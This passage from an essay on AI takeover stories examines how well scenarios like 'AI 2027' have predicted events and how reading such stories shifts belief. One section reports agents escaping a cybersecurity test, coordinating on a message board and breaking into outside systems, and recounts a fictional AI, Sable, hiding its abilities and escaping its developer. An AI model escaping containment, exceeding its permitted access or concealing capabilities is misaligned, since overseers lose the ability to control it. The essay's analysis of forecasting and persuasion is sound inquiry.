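1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

so AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the change, gives some reasons for caution. With other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the 1.9 could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9, which would make the 1.7 anything from about 1.1 to 2.5. METR called the 80 per cent very uncertain. It also removed from the public version of its report the evidence that extra computing power couldn't explain the change.

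The result surprised Lifland and colleagues. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent. They concluded that the model was probably wrong and published possible reasons. Forecasters ought to do this, but it also means that their dates have been unstable. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported in January that Kokotajlo had changed his mind and given humanity more time. The Chinese headline in November said he had changed his mind in the other direction. Lifland was much less sure than Kokotajlo in August, when Lifland's 80 per cent range for automated coding ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

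People were using the scenario before it had been graded against events. HotNews.ro reported that US Vice President JD Vance referred to it in May 2025, the month after it came out, while discussing the AI arms race with China.

The writers have done well on the general direction and moderately well on timing, though some of the politics has gone differently. None of these scores covers the ending. A reader at Second Thoughts described "AI 2027" as two stories, one in which things carry on fairly normally until early 2027 and one in which AI suddenly takes over most office work, and argued that the first doesn't imply the second. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He told Collier that "AI 2027" should be harder to get right than his 2021 story, which covered a few technological transitions, ending with agents, because it contains more of them, including an intelligence explosion.

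### Sable and the events of 2026

Parts of the Sable story resemble later events, though Yudkowsky and Soares never offered it as a prediction. In the book, copies of Sable find one another and break into their developer's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that they weren't.

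The motives seem to have differed. Sable escapes to pursue its own aims and hides what it is doing, whereas OpenAI's agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

In the story, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but hides this ability. AI did prove the hypothesis in November 2026, and the proof was widely publicized. Yudkowsky and Soares were right that AI might soon be capable of this, but their plot depends on Sable hiding what it can do, and a public proof is no evidence that an AI would do that.

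A detail that comes true supports a story's ending only if it is more likely when that ending is coming than when it isn't. Great mathematical ability is likely in almost any future with rapid progress in AI, including the good ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that someone with a 20 per cent credence in takeover thinks a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has a 90 per cent chance if takeover is coming and an 80 per cent chance if it isn't. After the proof, their credence should rise to 22 per cent. The break-ins are better evidence, because they bear on whether developers can keep AIs under control. If the same person thought the break-ins twice as likely if takeover is coming, their credence should rise from 20 per cent to 33.

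### The stories people forget

If 500 writers each publish a story with a 1 per cent chance of broadly coming true, about five will seem to have predicted the future. People will reprint those five stories and forget the rest. This selection problem also affects histories of conquest, but it is probably worse for stories, because failed expeditions leave evidence such as graves and letters, while novels that predict wrongly go out of print.

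Selective memory also affects how people see a single writer. Wells foresaw atomic bombs, and in 1903 he described something like tanks, but in 1901 he wrote that he couldn't imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocate its crew and sink. The same problem arises with exercises such as Dark Winter, in which American officials acted out a smallpox attack in June 2001. No such attack has followed.

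Some stories have misled people badly. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) opens by declaring that hundreds of millions of people will starve in the 1970s, then tells three stories about how the crisis might unfold. Ehrlich said that none of them would come true exactly as written, but that they showed the kinds of disaster to expect, and he challenged readers to write a more optimistic one. Terrible famines occurred in the following decades, but none on the scale he described. The world's population doubled while the share of people dying in famines fell, partly because farmers adopted better varieties of wheat and rice.

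Ehrlich's book sold millions of copies and helped make overpopulation a common fear of the time. Governments that shared the fear did harm. India sterilised more than six million men in a single year in the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure, though it had its own reasons and the book was at most a small part of the cause. Ehrlich presented his stories much as Yudkowsky and Soares present theirs, as examples of an outcome he thought almost certain. Although Wells's case shows that a wrong mechanism needn't matter, Ehrlich's shows that an author can disown the details of a story and still be wrong about the outcome.

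To find out how often such stories come true, researchers would have to choose a sample without knowing how the stories turned out, for example by taking every detailed story about a new technology or disaster that certain magazines and publishers released over ten years. Graders who didn't write the stories should score outcome, path and timing separately, and should decide beforehand what counts as a match. They should also record how surprising each claim was when it was written, so that obvious predictions, such as faster computers, get little credit. The researchers would also need ordinary forecasts from the same years for comparison, since being right half the time is unimpressive if a bare list of predictions did just as well.

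Some AI forecasts are already graded publicly. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the next year, and its writers grade them in the following edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. They grade their own predictions, but they do publish the misses. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, and states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. It rates only one of the essay's eight predictions as clearly wrong, three as on track, and four as still open or too early to grade. Sarma and colleagues list a shortage of resolved forecasts, and of independent checks on influential models, among the field's main weaknesses.

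No sample of stories that end in human extinction can be fair in this sense, because anyone who collects them must live in a world where none has come true. The record would look the same whether the danger had been tiny or people had been extremely lucky. The absence of such an event is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for hurricanes or famines. Researchers can learn more from the steps that would come before extinction, because people would still be alive to check whether those steps had happened.

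## Experiments on how stories change judgement

Most readers of a takeover story have to judge it long before anyone can know whether it was right. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how imagining, explaining or reading about an outcome changes people's estimates of its probability. The early experiments used everyday subjects such as elections and football, and researchers have only recently begun to test texts about AI in the same way.

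### Imagining an outcome

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. Both groups had lived through the same campaign, so at least one had changed its estimate without learning anything new about the candidates.

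In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major post-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

In each experiment, Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the outcome they had imagined, and their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. If takeover stories work the same way, a story that skips the decisive step could raise a reader's credence as much as one that fills it in. Someone who is more worried after reading the Sable story can't tell from the worry alone whether its explanation was good.

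*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an earlier experiment in which Lee Ross and colleagues had people read a psychiatric patient's case history, then explain why the patient might later have committed suicide or joined the Peace Corps. Explaining the event made people think it more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. In another study, people were still more confident a week later in a social theory they had been asked to explain. In a third, homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they got the chance.

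Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He concluded that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. He suggested that, to do the task, they temporarily assume the possibility is true and check how well it fits what they know, but don't do the same for the alternatives, which then seem weaker than they are. Readers of a long story make much the same assumption, since it is hard to follow a plot while constantly doubting that it is happening.

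### Explaining a different outcome

If the trouble comes from considering only one possibility, the obvious remedy is to consider another. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments on this remedy, with 150 participants. One was about how people assess new evidence on a social issue they already have views on, and the other about how they test a first impression of someone's personality. Some participants were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others had to consider the opposite, for example by asking how they would have judged a study if its results had favoured the other side. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair did. This makes sense, because biased people usually think they are already being fair.

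Hirt and Markman tested whether the second possibility had to be the opposite of the first. They gave 307 students information about two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful, including how each had answered questions about taking risks. Half of each firefighter's answers were risky and half were cautious, so the information showed no relationship between risk-taking and success. The students then explained why such a relationship might exist, or why it might not, and said what they themselves believed.

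| What the students explained | Average belief (1 = risk-takers do much worse, 7 = no relationship, 13 = risk-takers do much better) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.24 |
| Why risk-takers do worse | 5.87 |
| Why risk-taking makes no difference | 8.10 |
| Why risk-takers do better | 10.12 |
| Any two of these, in either order | 8.24 to 8.93 |

A single explanation moved the students' beliefs by about two points in either direction, and a second explanation removed nearly all of the effect, even when the two explanations weren't opposites. Students who explained "worse" and "no difference" ended up with the same beliefs as those who explained "better" and "no difference", so they weren't just averaging the two explanations. When they gave reasons for their answers, they often mentioned a relationship that nobody had asked them to explain. Hirt and Markman concluded that a second explanation gets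 people thinking about other possibilities in general.

In their next study, 548 students read about a coming game between two fictional high-school football teams. Students who explained a single result leaned towards the team they had imagined winning. Those who explained two results gave more balanced predictions, even when both results were wins for the same team, one narrow and one easy. Students who explained two wins for the same team still remembered more facts in its favour. In a third study, explaining a second outcome worked well only if that outcome seemed plausible.

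These results make Yudkowsky and Soares's invitation to sceptics, to write an equally detailed story with a good ending, look more useful, though other readers may need the exercise more. Someone who has just read the Sable story has an explanation for one outcome and not the other, and would probably benefit from writing a page or two in which somebody catches Sable. Reading an obviously silly happy ending wouldn't do much. It is also unclear whether reading a second story helps as much as writing one, since the students had to come up with the explanations themselves.

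### Getting absorbed in a story

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied how being absorbed in a story, which they called "transportation", affects people's beliefs. They measured it by asking readers how vividly they had pictured the events, how much the story had moved them and whether their minds had wandered. In 2000 they published four experiments with about 700 participants in total. In their main story, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre.

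The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs agreed with the story, for example about whether psychiatric patients should have less freedom. Absorbed readers also marked fewer "false notes" when asked to mark anything in the text that didn't ring true. The link between absorption and belief might only mean that people who already held those beliefs enjoyed the story more. To test that, Green and Brock made it harder for some readers to get absorbed, for example by asking them to look out for difficult words. Those readers' beliefs agreed with the story less.

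Telling readers that the story was fiction had little effect on their absorption or their beliefs. This is a problem for writers of illustrative stories, who usually rely on a disclaimer, because a reader can accept that the Sable story isn't a prediction and still come away thinking its events are more likely. The result about false notes is more worrying for anyone who hopes that detail will help critics, because a gripping story may contain plenty of steps to check while making readers less inclined to check them.

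### When experts work with scenarios

Stories can sway experts too. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political forecasts for two decades, tested some experts in exercises he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones and doubt themselves more readily. Foxes were generally the better forecasters. But when experts worked through scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan, the foxes' probabilities rose more than the hedgehogs' did. The foxes could see how each story might come true, and they gave so much probability to so many outcomes that the total came to well over 100 per cent.

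Hedgehogs resisted because they rejected stories that didn't fit their big idea, which isn't a good method. Open-minded readers of AI scenarios have a simpler protection, which is to check that their probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Suppose that exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and that after reading a story about each, someone gives them 60, 50 and 40 per cent. The total is 150, so at least one figure is too high. Dividing each by 1.5 gives 40, 33 and 27 per cent. This doesn't show which story was misleading, but it stops all three from raising the reader's estimates at once.

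Tetlock's result seems to conflict with the finding that explaining two outcomes helps, but the tasks were different. Hirt and Markman's students placed a single mark on a scale between two teams, so raising one team's chances lowered the other's. Tetlock's experts judged several outcomes separately, so they could raise the chances of more than one.

Scenario planning can help people recognise how uncertain the future is. People asked for a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the right answer usually give one that is much too narrow. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that management students gave wider ranges after building several scenarios. In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf studied framing bias, in which people often choose differently when the same options are described as gains instead of losses. Management students who did a scenario exercise were less prone to this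 bias than students who used ordinary planning tools.

Shardul Phadnis and colleagues had less encouraging results in 2015, when they ran three field experiments with practising planners. Scenarios didn't make the planners more or less confident overall. They liked an investment more after a scenario in which it would be useful, and less after one in which it wouldn't. However, planners who used several scenarios became more inclined to choose flexible options.

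Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, asked people to explain why employees at a burger chain kept stealing food. Participants who had to give more than one explanation gave more detailed alternatives and were more willing to look for information before acting. A drawback was that having several good explanations could also make people feel they didn't need more data. Litchfield and Fan noted that rigorous studies of scenario planning were scarce.

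Writing scenarios can also bring up harms that specialists miss. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, collected short stories from 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators about how generative AI might damage the news five years in the future. They used the stories to map possible harms and remedies, and found that the three groups expected different things. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that writing the stories improved anyone's judgement. But a story can add to a list of possible harms without being probable.

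### Tests of writing about AI risk

Scott Alexander ran an early experiment on AI-risk writing in 2016, when the subject was much less familiar, and reported it on his blog Slate Star Codex in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. He assigned more than 3,000 readers to one of five essays based on the last digit of their birth dates. Four essays argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation.

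Readers' concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. About two-thirds of the effect remained after a month, although more than a third of the participants didn't return for the second survey. The four AI essays didn't differ significantly in their effect, but readers of all four were more concerned than the placebo group. A commenter suspected that some readers were being polite to a blogger they liked. Alexander had tried to limit this by not asking half the sample how concerned they were before they read, so that they had no earlier figure to raise. That half gave much the same answers as the other.

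In answer to Alexander's separate questions, people rated the chance that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity at 6.8 out of 10 before reading anything and 7.1 afterwards. They gave lower ratings to the chance that human-level AI would arrive before 2100 (5.7) and that it would become superintelligent within a year (4.8). Alexander had expected more resistance to the idea that humanity would lose. For this audience, at least, the lack of a specified path to victory wasn't the main obstacle to belief. But most of them already knew the arguments, and critics such as Aegeus would presumably have given lower ratings.

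Researchers have since tested larger and less committed samples. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. On a five-point scale, the existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The effect is modest, but the headlines took only a minute or two to read. Participants in every group still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

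Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tried longer texts. They gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, and surveyed them before and after. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less faith in safety testing. The first result is more reliable because the question was the same both times, while the questions about safety testing changed, so some of the difference there could be due to the wording. The data were inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about people losing control of AI, the topic closest to takeover. In the main part of the study, another 718 people read neutral descriptions of AI. Describing AI in human terms, as something that thinks and decides, made little or no difference to their opinions.

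Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments. Both surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, though more than half didn't change their answer.

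| How much people already knew about the topic | Number | Estimate went up | Estimate went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers would change their estimates more than experts if the talk told them something new, but also if they were just easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares take the fact that people also became more confident in their estimates as a sign of real updating, but an eloquent, mistaken speaker could produce the same pattern. The survey had no control group, one of its two authors was the speaker, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The result in the expert row depends on two people who lowered their estimates.

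None of these experiments compared a takeover story with a plain argument for the same conclusion, so they can't show how much of an effect comes from the story. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would make that comparison fairly easy, because Part I presents the argument and Part II tells the Sable story. Researchers could give Part I to one group, Part II to another and both to a third, then ask everyone about the outcome and specific steps. They could also insert a technical mistake into some copies of the story and count how many readers noticed it.

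### Yudkowsky's warning about fiction

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence is one of the best-known warnings against learning from stories. In it, he complained that people who discuss AI bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as though the films were past cases. A writer chooses what happens in a film, so its events aren't evidence of what is likely. He thought that even using a film as a starting point for discussion did harm, because people who begin from *The Terminator* and then correct for its flaws will probably stay too close to it, and will never think of many possibilities that resemble no film.

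He has also written a lot of fiction. Dwarkesh Patel asked him when fiction explains something better than non-fiction, and he said it was better for conveying "experience rather than knowledge". He added that he finds fiction much easier to write, and that 100,000 words of it might take him no more effort than 10,000 words of non-fiction.

The two views are compatible if the fiction stays within that role. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* conveys what it is like to argue with someone who can't imagine a much better player, and readers don't need to believe that Mr. Humman exists to recognise the experience. (Several readers who agreed with its message still found it tiresome, and doubted that anyone who disagreed would finish it.) The Sable story is harder to keep to that role because it also makes claims about the world, such as how an AI might steal its weights and get into a laboratory,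 and readers may remember these as knowledge. By the 2007 essay's reasoning, Sable is also a starting point, so readers who correct for its flaws may still expect something too much like it.

### Do the stories steer policy?

Some sociologists worry more about how stories affect institutions than about how they affect individual readers. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three texts: MIRI's *The Problem*, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen for faster technological progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on harm to marginalised people. They argue that all three treat the future of AI as nearly fixed unless people adopt one drastic remedy (for MIRI, a global "off switch"), and that this narrows the options governments consider.

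In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) complains more broadly about "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that people don't recognise as fiction because engineers and investors present them in technical language. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that these fictions attract money, create urgency and make private companies look like the proper guardians of humanity's future. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said more mildly that books about superintelligence contain "wonderful stories" that make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

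The criticism has some force, since a US vice president mentioned "AI 2027", and few research papers get that kind of attention. But Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they haven't shown how such ideas reach policymakers, and they analysed only one text from each camp. MIRI's text is also a conditional warning about what will happen if nobody intervenes, and it asks governments to act. A call for a worldwide halt seems unlikely to help companies raise money to build AI, although critics would answer that describing AI as all-powerful is good advertising whatever the writer intends.

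*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes, premise by premise, the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. One premise is that such talk increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment, and the faster progress then made more people worry about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument directly and found no consistent sign that reading about existential risk made people less concerned about present harms. In their second study, ratings of how serious present harms would be fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, but the result was borderline and the larger third study didn't replicate it.

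Scary stories may not be a very effective way to get public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction haven't produced a lasting public movement.

These replies are about the public, but the sociologists' argument is mainly about institutions. A citizen can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliamentary committee can find time for hearings on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, therefore treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. Answering it would require comparing budgets, hearings and staff before and after a story became popular. Even if stories do shift attention towards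 superintelligence, the shift would be a distortion only if the danger deserved less attention than it got. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to an editorial in *Nature* that called for less talk of AI doomsday, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

### A way to read a takeover story

The experiments suggest four steps for a reader who wants to learn from a story without being carried along by it, though nobody seems to have tested them together:

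1. Write down a credence before reading, with the main reasons for it.
2. Read or write an equally detailed and believable story for each outcome.
3. List what the stories taught, leaving out how vivid they were, and check each item against something outside them.
4. Change the credence only as far as the list justifies, and make sure that the outcomes add up to 100 per cent.

"AI 2027" is convenient for practice because it has two endings, which split at a committee's vote on whether to keep using a suspect AI. A reader could estimate the chance that a real company in that position would keep using the AI.

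The reader first puts the chance at 50 per cent if a rival is close behind and 30 per cent if not. The reader thinks both situations are equally likely, so the overall estimate is 40 per cent. About 60 per cent feels right to the reader after reading the race ending, and more like 50 after the slowdown ending. The "miracles" that Max Harms objected to come after the vote, so the slowdown ending is still a believable account of a committee deciding to stop, which is all that matters for this question.

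The reader then makes the list. In the story, a Chinese rival is only two months behind. That detail is invented, but it prompts the reader to look up how big such leads really are, and the AI Futures Project's own grading put the lead among the top American companies at no more than two months. The reader now thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival would be close:

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 30 = 48 per cent

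The story also puts government officials on the committee, whereas the reader had assumed that managers would decide alone. The reader finds little evidence either way, guesses there is a one-in-three chance that officials would have a say, and thinks their involvement would lower the chance of carrying on by 9 percentage points. The reader therefore subtracts 3 points, which leaves 45 per cent. The reader also lists the names of the AIs, the 6–4 vote and the dread of the final pages, then crosses them out because they are not evidence of what a real company would do.

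So the reader should move from 40 to 45 per cent, even though 60 felt right after reading only the race ending. If nothing on the list had survived the check, the reader should have stayed at 40 per cent, however good the story was.
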